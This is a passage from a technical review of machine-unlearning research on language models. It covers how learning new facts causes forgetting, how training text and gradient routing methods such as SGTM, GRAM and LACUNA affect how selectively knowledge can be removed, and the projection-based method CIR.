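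In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When the researchers trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion weights lost 11 to 12 points. The small model's accuracy fell more, from 64% to 43%, on facts it had known less firmly, which it had answered correctly under some prompts but not others. This would be expected if a fact is lost when interference exceeds its margin.

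### Interference, lack of room or a habit of guessing

Such a loss could also have other causes. Training rewards the model for giving definite answers about things it has not encountered before, so it may learn to guess. The model may also run out of capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations from interference.

One experiment used invented places, each assigned at random to a real country. Some had names assembled from pieces of real place names, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both. The model learned all the new facts in every condition, even with a million of them.

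With name-like places, the loss on real places grew sharply with the number of new facts and reached 39 points at a million. With identifiers it never exceeded 4 points. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers, which gave four levels of overlap:

| Name of the invented place | Average overlap with real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
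|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the model had been short of room, a million identifiers should have displaced about as much as a million names, so the result rules out a shortage in this experiment. A shortage was already unlikely. Picking one of about 200 countries takes around 7.6 bits, so a million facts need under 8 million bits. A model of this size could hold about a billion bits, at the 0.7 bits per weight of a full linear memory. A nearly full model might behave differently.

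A general habit of guessing should also have appeared in both conditions, because both required the model to give an answer about an unfamiliar place. A narrower habit of guessing only when a name looks like a place is harder to rule out, because it would also make the damage rise with resemblance to real names.

Changing the answers made little difference. With a million new facts, places with name-like names caused a drop of 38 to 41 points whether their countries were real, invented or random labels, and places named with identifiers caused a drop of about 4. The researchers also measured how far the activations for held-out places moved during training, as one minus the cosine similarity with their original position. The shift was about 5% in the first pass with both kinds of name, then stopped with identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like names.

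### Learning without the loss

Kaplan and colleagues could prevent most of the forgetting with self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to its own earlier predictions. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained the original on known and unknown facts together, minimizing

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)$$

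The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the frozen copy. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, to 91%. The model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training.

The penalty uses only the training examples, so it needs no list of old facts to protect. It can still protect those facts because it limits changes in the relative probabilities of competing answers, and the same answers compete in questions about real places. Two variants support this account. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked almost as well as applying it to all tokens, with a loss of about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the loss unchanged at about 10 points.

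Methods that instead restrict how the weights change did much worse. LoRA, the best of them, kept accuracy on the held-out facts at 83%, and a penalty on the distance from earlier weights kept it at 81%. This is consistent with the theoretical point that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of which facts it will disturb.

UNDIAL applies a related idea to unlearning. But Kaplan and colleagues' result doesn't show that this would prevent collateral damage, because a penalty that preserves existing answers conflicts less with adding a fact than with removing one.

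The researchers also trained only some of the weights:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| MLP layers | 94% | 78% |
| Input matrices of the MLP layers | 24% | 88% |
| Output matrix of the MLP layers | 9% | 92% |
| Attention layers | 1% | 93% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This is useful for teaching a model a format or style when it does not need to learn the facts in the examples, but it is not a way to store facts without interference. In the larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one attention matrix per layer to avoid it. This fits the theoretical result that attention can also store facts.

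Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data, where facts appear only incidentally. After training on 15,000 such examples, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with the standard method, 1.7 points below with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the two remedies differed by about two questions.

### The wording and layout of the training text

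An engineer who removes a fact has to work with whatever text the model learned it from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, asked whether that text affects how well the model can forget the fact. They taught models the same facts using different texts and then applied the same unlearning methods.

One of their collections contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, adapted from the family relations in the deep unlearning benchmark. In the simplest condition, each fact appears in one sentence, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." In others, facts appear in three wordings, or in passages that each describe one person's family and career. The forget set is usually 100 facts chosen at random, so a typical passage contains about one fact to forget and eight to keep.

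The researchers unlearned with gradient ascent and with task vectors, using sentences the models had not seen in training. At each strength of unlearning, they recorded the average probability of the right answer for the forgotten facts and for the retained facts, each as a fraction of its starting value. They plotted the retained facts against the forgotten ones and took the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means both groups decline at the same rate, so the method is not selective at all.

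| Training text | Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | Llama 2 7B, task vector | Gemma 2 2B, gradient ascent | Gemma 2 2B, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings, forget set only | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings, retain set only | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Three wordings, all facts | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Mixed passages | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
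| Mixed passages, one sentence per fact | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Passages forgotten whole | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Facts were harder to remove when only the forget set had extra wordings, and easier to protect when only the retain set had them. When every fact had three wordings, unlearning was slightly more selective than when each had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording gives a model's knowledge more structure, which makes individual facts easier to target.

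That last result is the least secure. In the preprint, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), paraphrased training did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons. Half of those comparisons used an area not adjusted for starting knowledge, which favours models that knew the facts better to begin with. The preprint also covered Llama 3 8B, which the final paper omits. With unseen wordings, paraphrased training lowered that model's adjusted area in three of four cases.

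The layout of the passages had a larger effect. When one passage wove together facts to forget and facts to keep, unlearning was barely selective. Adding training on the retained facts raised the area for Llama 2 to only 0.52–0.56. Most of the selectivity returned when the researchers gave each fact its own sentence within the same passages.

They also report that forgetting whole passages is easier than forgetting single facts within them, and the areas in the table are consistent with this. Their other measure supports it less. When gradient ascent had reduced the probability of forgotten facts in Llama 2 to 10%, the probability of retained facts was 11% with mixed passages and 11% to 12% with passages forgotten whole. With one sentence per fact, it was 18% to 19%. Even this is a heavy loss, since models trained on single sentences started at an average of about 47% and kept only 16% or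 17% at the same point.

### What else changes with the data

All three studies vary the data to vary entanglement, but changing the data also changes how hard the task is. In the image experiment, the retrained model correctly classified 95% of the low-entanglement forget set and 77% of the high-entanglement set. The high-entanglement images were harder to recognize without training on them, and their average memorization score was higher, at 0.39 compared with 0.08. This is why the score for doing no unlearning fell from 0.94 to 0.76. The score for gradient ascent fell by almost the same amount, from 0.93 to 0.77, so its decline may have had little to do with damage spreading between entangled images.

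Kaplan and colleagues controlled their comparison more closely, but a name like Bergadena differs from an identifier in more than its overlap with real cities. Its spelling suggests a country, and the random assignments teach the model to ignore that information. This could weaken its answers about real places whose countries it partly infers from their names. Every identifier also begins with "Loc_", which makes the new facts easier to separate from the old.

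In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the number of passes through the data stayed the same, so a fact with three wordings appeared three times as often as a fact with one. Krishnan and colleagues' results on frequent facts suggest that this repetition alone could explain why facts with three wordings were harder to remove and easier to keep. Forgetting whole passages also changes the request from scattered facts about many people to everything about a few. A model can meet the second request by reacting to a handful of names.

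Comparing woven passages with separate sentences avoids most of these problems, since the facts, their grouping and the forget set all stay the same. The models also learned the facts about equally well from both formats. According to the preprint, Llama 2's average probability of the right answer was 46% after training on woven passages and 47% after training on separate sentences. But the separate sentences also resemble the ones that the researchers used for unlearning, so the unlearning updates may have matched the stored form of those facts better. To rule that out, an experiment would have to keep the training text identical and vary only the weights that store each fact.

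## Experiments that control which weights hold the knowledge

Engineers can choose which weights learn from each piece of training text. By varying that choice while keeping the text the same, they can train models that store the same facts in different places. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to do this. Two later groups used versions of it to study unlearning. One varied how far a model separated biology from its other knowledge, and the other recorded which weights had learned a set of invented personal details.

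### How gradient routing works

Training on an example involves a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out the gradient for every weight. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. For each example, engineers choose a mask $m$, usually 0 or 1, for some of the activations. The program then replaces an activation $a$ with

$$x=m\,a+(1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

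where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The result always equals $a$, so the predictions stay the same. When $m=1$ the gradient passes through as usual. When $m=0$ it stops there, and the weights that produced the activation learn nothing through it.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights on web text and routed every prediction of the word "California" to one of the numbers that pass between layers. In 13 of the 20 layers, these predictions could train only the weights that write to that number. After training, the words most closely aligned with it were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". The researchers had not routed the names of the other states, so related knowledge had ended up in the same place without being labelled.

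### Which examples update which weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. They reserve a small part of every layer for the topic that they may later want to remove. In a Wikipedia model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They then treated the training examples in three ways:

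| Examples | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles labelled as biology | Normal | Gradients of the unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | Normal | Normal | All |

When the model trains on a biology article, it can use knowledge of grammar and chemistry from anywhere in the network, but the article changes only the reserved weights. The examples in the second row train the model to work without the reserved weights, which do not change because a neuron whose weights are all zero has no activity and passes back no gradient. The third row is ordinary training. Afterwards, an engineer can remove the topic by setting the reserved weights to zero.

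The original method blocks gradients at the activations. This also changes what earlier layers learn, and it still lets some of the unreserved weights learn from the unwanted text. SGTM instead calculates every gradient from that text normally, then discards those for the unreserved weights.

### Why unlabelled examples are partly absorbed

Labels never catch all the biology in the training data. An article filed under medicine may explain how a virus enters a cell, and training on it updates all the weights. Cloud and colleagues proposed that much of this unlabelled biology still ends up in the reserved weights, an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled articles first creates useful biological features in the reserved weights. Those features then help predict the unlabelled biology, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

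The gradient rule from the theory section shows how large this effect could be. If the model gives the right word a probability of 10%, the gradient on that word's score is −0.9. If the reserved weights have already raised the probability to 80%, the gradient is only −0.2, so the other weights get less than a quarter of the training signal to learn the same thing.

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left about 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, 20% of the Spanish text, and deleted the reserved weights after training. The model then predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, a ratio called leakage, whereas a model trained on filtered data would learn from everything the filter missed. In their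 largest model, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models.

Shilov and colleagues also measured which weights received the gradients when masking was switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much stronger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. But the unreserved weights received nearly as much gradient from Spanish as from English, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Spanish is also an easy case because it has many words that English lacks, whereas biology and medicine share most of their vocabulary.

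### Deleting the reserved weights

To make losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues converted them into training compute. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model could do equally well with 38% less compute. They compared SGTM, after deletion, with two models trained on filtered text:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
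| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and adjacent topics | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM with reserved weights deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because they trained on other articles in the time saved. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it harmed knowledge of adjacent topics more than filtering out the biology articles did. Some of that harm is unavoidable because biology knowledge helps a model predict medical text, but the comparison does not show how much.

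The deletion was hard to reverse. The researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it performed as well on biology as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps for the SGTM model, 325 or 350 for models trained on filtered data, and 50 for an ordinary model unlearned with RMU. SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge could have slowed its recovery, so they also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, the SGTM model recovered about as slowly as the model trained without biology articles, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology was evidently easier to recover.

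Routing knowledge to particular neurons does not guarantee that the rest of the network can work without them. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words connected with virology to a few neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became selective only after the model was repaired with 32 steps of training on web text. After this repair and a short attempt to restore the virology from two examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text.

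In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found the same dependence when they masked gradients to confine repeated stories to separate neurons. Their model was worse at predicting new stories even before they removed those neurons, and removal made it worse still. They attribute this to co-adaptation, in which neurons that train separately still come to rely on one another because they work together in every forward pass. The second row of the SGTM table lists a safeguard against co-adaptation.

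Another drawback of SGTM is that, with the standard settings, the model was bad at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by reserving more neurons and letting biology articles update some shared weights. With these changes, the penalty after deletion was 88%, so some biology remained in the shared weights.

### Larger models and smaller units

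Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every sensitive domain, such as virology or cybersecurity. At each model size, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that domain's data out of training. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, GRAM removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Without its modules, the GRAM model did as well on the removed domains as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports experiments with models of 8 and 32 billion weights, but on unwanted behaviours instead of facts.

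GRAM separates whole domains, while Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried to separate about six million individual Wikipedia articles in a model with a billion weights. Each MLP layer has 500 neurons that every article uses and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article is assigned a random 100. Each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles on average, but two articles share only about 1.25 pool neurons on average. The method does not block any gradients, so the 500 shared neurons can also learn an article's details. However, training on millions of other articles keeps disrupting what the shared neurons have learned, and the details survive mainly in the article's 100 pool neurons.

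When the researchers ran the model with the neurons of the most similar article instead, it lost most of the facts found only in the original article and kept the facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as a retrained model did. By contrast, gradient ascent and NPO reduced both kinds of knowledge at about the same rate. A model can therefore learn from natural text without storing its facts inseparably. However, the system has to identify which article's neurons to switch on for each question.

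All these methods require decisions before training, and none removes overlap in the subject matter itself. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially. Anthropic worked on GRAM, and its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* repeats this warning and says the company has not applied GRAM to any production model.

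### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM's masking to train models that separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees. They then applied ordinary unlearning methods to all of the models instead of deleting the reserved weights. The methods used no information about how the models had been trained.

The researchers trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles. One was trained normally throughout, and the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They kept the masked steps together at the end because they expected that even a few, if scattered throughout training, would let absorption separate biology substantially.

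To check that the models really differed, they ran 1,024 test examples from each domain through each model. They averaged the final layer's activations over each example and rescaled the result to length 1. This gave a cloud of points for each domain, and they compared the clouds in three ways:

- The entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues falls as the clouds separate.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity of points within a cloud with the similarity of points in different clouds. With $\bar k$ for the average similarity of two points, it is $\bar k(X,X)+\bar k(Y,Y)-2\bar k(X,Y)$. If the average is 0.8 within each cloud and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6. For two identical distributions it is zero.
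- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto a random line, pairs the points in order along it, and averages the squared gaps. Points at 1 and 2 in one cloud and at 4 and 5 in the other are 3 apart, giving 9. The researchers averaged this over 512 lines.

All three measures showed biology moving away from the retained topics as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models were closer to two groups of three than to an even scale. Biology also moved away from the adjacent topics, about two thirds as far. As a control, the researchers compared the adjacent and retained topics, which SGTM had treated alike. These also separated, a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this, since the adjacent articles contain a good deal of unlabelled biology.

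### The same unlearning methods on all six models

The three unlearning methods cause damage in different ways. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) uses the basic unlearning objective, but multiplies each token's part of the forget loss by $p^{0.1}$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. A token at 90% gets a weight of 0.99 and one at 1% gets 0.63, so a token's weight falls as the model forgets it.

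Weight divergence regularization (WDR) does not train on the forget set at all. It trains on retained text while pushing the weights $\theta$ away from their original values $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. Knowledge tends to decay when the retained text does not keep refreshing it. In this experiment, RMU steered one layer's activations for biology text towards random directions while holding its activations for retained text in place. It changed only the MLP weights of that layer and the two before it.

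The researchers ran each method at four to six settings, with five repeats of each. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the right token had fallen by a third. The table shows how much more the ordinary model lost at that point than the most separated models.

| Method | Cost to retained topics | Cost to adjacent topics |
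|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as high | Higher, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

WGA gives the clearest result. The six models split into the same two groups as they did on the measures of separation, and the ordinary model did worst at every level of forgetting. The result for adjacent topics is especially useful because none of the methods trained on those topics.

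The WDR result is weak even for retained topics, where the error ranges also overlap. WDR pushes weights away from their starting values whether or not they relate to biology, so it may be less able to benefit from the separation. Under RMU, the model with only 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, although its activations were still in the more entangled group. RMU also did only about a hundredth as much harm to retained knowledge as WDR, so its factor of four is the ratio of two very small losses. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences on adjacent topics under RMU may be too small to measure.

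### Whether entanglement made the difference

Using the same forget set on every model avoids the main weakness of the earlier image experiments, in which the more entangled forget sets were also harder to recognize. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They varied it by changing the training procedure, which may also have changed other properties of the models.

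How well the models knew biology is probably one of them. The researchers reserved the same number of heads and neurons and masked the same share of examples as Shilov and colleagues had in the model that was so bad at biology before deletion. They tried to allow for differences by measuring each model's losses from its own starting point. But a rise of 0.4 may be easier to produce in a model that is already unsure. In the linear theory, the damage to a retained fact B for each unit of forgetting of fact A is about

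$$\frac{\Delta L_B}{\Delta L_A}\approx\frac{(g_A\cdot g_B)(k_A\cdot k_B)}{|g_A|^2\,|k_A|^2}$$

A model that predicts A less confidently has a longer output gradient $g_A$. Doubling the gradient's length halves the ratio even if the keys overlap just as much. This could account for part of the fully masked model's advantage. It explains the 60% model's result less convincingly, because that model was trained normally on biology for the first 40% of the steps and did about as well.

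Masking also changes two kinds of entanglement. It separates the activations, which the researchers measured, and it moves biology knowledge into reserved weights, which they did not measure. Either change could have reduced the damage. The models were also trained to predict other text with the reserved weights switched off, so an unlearning method could have disabled those weights with little harm to those predictions. Ordinary models aren't trained this way and have no comparable set of weights.

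The experiment covers only one topic, uses small models with 254 million weights, and measures prediction loss instead of answers to questions. The five repeats account for chance differences between unlearning runs, but the researchers trained only one model at each level of masking, so the good result for the 20% model under RMU might not recur in a second model trained the same way. The published settings also list a batch size of 16, whereas Shilov and colleagues used 512. Over 9,689 steps, a batch size of 16 would process only 159 million of the 3.7 billion tokens. The listed batch size may be per processor, but if it is the full batch, all six models had very little training.

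With those reservations, this is the most direct evidence so far that the way a model stores its knowledge affects how much else it loses when it is made to forget something. Under WGA the difference is large, even though the method had no information about where the biology knowledge was stored.

### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold a fact. They continued training two existing models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 billion, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all of them.

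Three of the groups were to be forgotten and three retained, so the personal data to be forgotten had changed only a known set of weights, 15% of those eligible. The unlearning tests covered email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers that the models could reproduce after training.

The localization score is the area under a curve that compares hits with false alarms. If one weight is drawn at random from those that learned the data to be forgotten, and another from those that did not, the score is the probability that the unlearning method changed the first weight more. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the measure, "more" means a larger change or one that more clearly reverses what the weight had learned. The researchers tried several such measures and reported each method's highest score.

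They tested SimNPO, which trains all the weights, and two methods that first choose where to intervene. AlphaEdit changes selected MLP matrices, and MemFlex selects parts of the network where the gradients for the data to forget and the data to keep point in different directions. A fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the weights that learned the data to be forgotten and changes only those, using the basic unlearning objective. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Recall is the share of tokens that the model still got right.

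| Method | Localization score | Recall of forgotten details | Recall of retained details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

The best ordinary method picked the right weight 51.5% of the time, and scores were almost the same for the other kinds of detail and the larger model. OracleGrad scores high by construction, because it could change only the permitted weights. Its score would fall below 1 if, for example, about 17% of those weights did not move, since they would tie with the frozen ones.

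In the larger model, SimNPO's good results also came with a drop of 25 to 31 points in MMLU score, depending on the kind of detail the model had to forget. With OracleGrad, the largest drop was 1.5 points.

### Why a method can succeed in the wrong weights

As the linear theory shows, gradient methods score near chance because a weight's gradient depends on what the weight does now, not on whether it changed when the model learned the fact.

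Suppose an output is the weighted sum of two activations, and both weights start at 1. A fact with the activations (1, 1) gives an output of 2. An engineer teaches the model to output 4 by changing only the first weight, so the weights become 3 and 1. To undo this, gradient descent on the difference from the original output changes both weights equally, because both activations are 1. The weights become 2 and 0 and the output returns to 2, so the fact is gone as measured by the output.

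However, an input with the activations (1, −1) gave 0 before the model learned the fact and 2 afterwards, and it still gives 2 after the unlearning. An oracle would restore the weights to 1 and 1, which would return this output to 0. A method can therefore get the tested answer exactly right and still leave traces elsewhere that further training may be able to use.

Boglioni and colleagues looked for such traces by fine-tuning the unlearned models on other people's personal details. They then asked for each of the 100 forgotten details 200 times and counted it as leaked if the right answer appeared at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many.

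This advantage did not hold for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, where SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers, although the method's localization score there was 0.500. Email addresses are also easier to guess from a person's name than licence numbers are, so some of the leaked addresses may be lucky guesses.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad and SimNPO have different objectives. Running OracleGrad's objective on a random 15% of the weights would be a better control. Lee and colleagues ran a control of this kind and found that the right location did not clearly help, but they did not test relearning, where LACUNA suggests location might matter.

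### What randomly assigned storage leaves out

LACUNA scatters each group's data over individual weights, so a single neuron has some weights that belong to one group, some that belong to another, and many that belong to none. Ordinary training changes weights in a more regular pattern, the outer product of a key and a gradient. A method that finds naturally stored facts well by choosing layers or neurons could still score 0.5 on LACUNA, because no choice of whole neurons matches a random scatter. Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized the data equally well. They used scattered weights for the unlearning experiments because these require no assumptions about the architecture.

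The scatter is also very hard to detect from the weights themselves. A classifier for recognizing masked weights scored 0.485 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.438. This prevents methods from scoring well just by detecting which weights were masked, but it also means that a method may score low because the weights contain no usable clues, not necessarily because it failed to use them.

The assigned share of weights was close to the minimum that worked. With 1% or 2% of the weights for each group, neither model memorized the data well enough to be useful, and even with 5% they memorized less than models that could use every weight. Without this restriction, the models would presumably have spread the same facts across more weights. Boglioni and colleagues warn that dense models may not store their memories in a very localized way.

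The setup's most important omission for studying selective forgetting is that it doesn't include facts that share weights. Training stored the groups to forget and to retain in separate weights, and the people in the two groups are unrelated. The questions for the two groups also always covered different kinds of detail, such as email addresses for one and birth cities for the other, because some methods did badly when both covered the same kind. OracleGrad therefore never had to remove a fact from weights that also held a related one.

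### Varying entanglement and revealing location

Wybitul and colleagues varied how separate the biology knowledge was from the model's other knowledge. They did not give the unlearning methods its location, but the methods still did less damage when the separation was greater. Boglioni and colleagues kept the separation fixed and gave one method the location, and that method forgot thoroughly with little damage. Neither result shows whether knowing the location would help when the facts are entangled. If two facts depended on exactly the same weights, an engineer who knew which weights those were would still not know how to change one fact and keep the other.

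Researchers could test this with LACUNA's masks. They could assign the facts about two groups of people to sets of weights that overlap by 0%, 50% or 100%, train every model on the same text, and then remove the facts about one group, both with and without the map. If the damage to the other group's facts rose with the overlap, the shared weights would be the likely cause, because the facts and their wording would be the same in every model.

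## Tests of unlearning methods that separate shared from specific structure

Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other knowledge during training. The facts in a finished model already share weights, but an engineer can still try to split each weight change into a part that affects many facts and a part specific to the target, and apply only the second. If sharing is why unlearning damages other knowledge, this should reduce the damage, so each such method also tests that explanation.

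### What a projection costs

According to the gradient-overlap rule, a small step on fact A disturbs fact B in proportion to the overlap between their keys. A projection removes that overlap by deleting part of A's key before the update.

Suppose B has the key (1, 0) and A has the key (0.6, 0.8), so they share the first direction. An update along A's key that moves A's output by 1 also moves B's by 0.6. Deleting the first component leaves (0, 0.8). An update along this shortened key doesn't move B's output at all, but it moves A's by only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For unit keys with overlap $c$, the effect that remains on A is $1-c^2$:

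| Overlap between the keys | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect left on A | 100% | 64% | 19% | 2% | 0% |

When the keys coincide, nothing remains, and the engineer has to separate the facts in the layer's output or in some other layer.

With less overlap, a larger step can make up for the loss. The projected update has to be about 1.6 times as large to move A's output by a full unit. If a third, unprotected fact, C, has the key (0, 1), the ordinary update moves C's output by 0.8 and the enlarged projected update moves it by 1.25, so protecting B increases the unwanted change to C.

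### How much two capitals share

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* begins by measuring how much facts share parameters in Llama 3.2 1B. Sondej and Yang computed the weight change that would make the model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the corresponding change for Spain and Madrid. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.84, which they describe as unlearning the Spanish fact 84% as strongly as the French one. But cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the Spanish gradient were half as long as the French one, a small step to unlearn the French fact would raise the loss on the Spanish fact by only 42% as much as the loss on the French fact.

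The similarity was lower for more distant facts. It was 37% and 19% for prompts whose answers were the fictional cities Solitude and Edoras, and about 10% for the fact that salt contains sodium. It was roughly zero for the sentence "The library is quiet".

In the theory section's invented example, unlearning France's capital slightly improved the Italian fact, but the real model behaved differently. A figure of 0.84 suggests that the keys were similar and that the output gradients for Paris and Madrid mostly pushed in the same direction. Sondej and Yang offer a plausible reason. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" in many ways, including by forgetting what "capital" means or that an answer should follow the word "is".

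### Stripes in the weight changes

Each update is an outer product of the key and the output gradient, so a large entry in the key produces a column of large weight changes, and a large entry in the output gradient produces a row. These columns and rows appeared as stripes when Sondej and Yang coloured the weights to show which changes carried over to a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", and which disrupted the Spanish fact.

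They then used the fact about Italy's capital to guess which weight changes would harm facts about other countries. Filtering out individual weights left some of the damage, because the weights at risk for Italy did not exactly match those for Spain. The two countries shared more of their rows and columns, and filtering out whole rows and columns reduced the disruption of the Spanish fact, relative to the effect on the paraphrase, from 33% to 5%.

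Each row or column still corresponds to one vector entry, and under superposition each entry helps represent several features, some of them specific to France. The full method therefore removes directions instead of entries.

### Collapsing the common directions

The method, CIR, works in repeated passes through the forget set:

1. The model processes the text, and the program saves the activations that enter each MLP and the gradients at its outputs.
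2. After the pass, the program computes the average of each collection and its principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most.
3. On the next pass, it removes from each activation $a$ the part that lies along the average and the first 24 components:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot u)\,u,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

4. It does the same to the gradients with 36 components, multiplies the two purified vectors to get the weight change, and applies it.

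Here $u$ is the average scaled to length 1 and the $p_i$ are the components. The program recomputes them after every pass because they drift as the model changes.

CIR needs no list of facts to protect. It relies on the assumption that whatever many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being removed. Sondej and Yang expect this assumption to fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the unwanted representations may be common too. It should also fail when the forget set consists of many paraphrases of one fact, because the fact's own direction would then be common. Two facts about the same obscure enzyme might share a direction too rare to be among the first 24. CIR would then leave that direction in the update, and removing one fact would damage the other.

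### The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on 144 questions about hazardous biology and 203 about cybersecurity, with a fifth of each set aside for tuning. They compared it with GradDiff and with Circuit Breakers, a method that turns the vectors passing between layers away from their original directions. CIR's own loss does something similar to each MLP's output:

$$L=\frac{\max(0,\;m\cdot m_0)}{\text{average of }|m_0|^2}$$

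where $m$ is the current output for the forget text and $m_0$ the original one. Once the two are at right angles the loss is zero and the push to forget stops.

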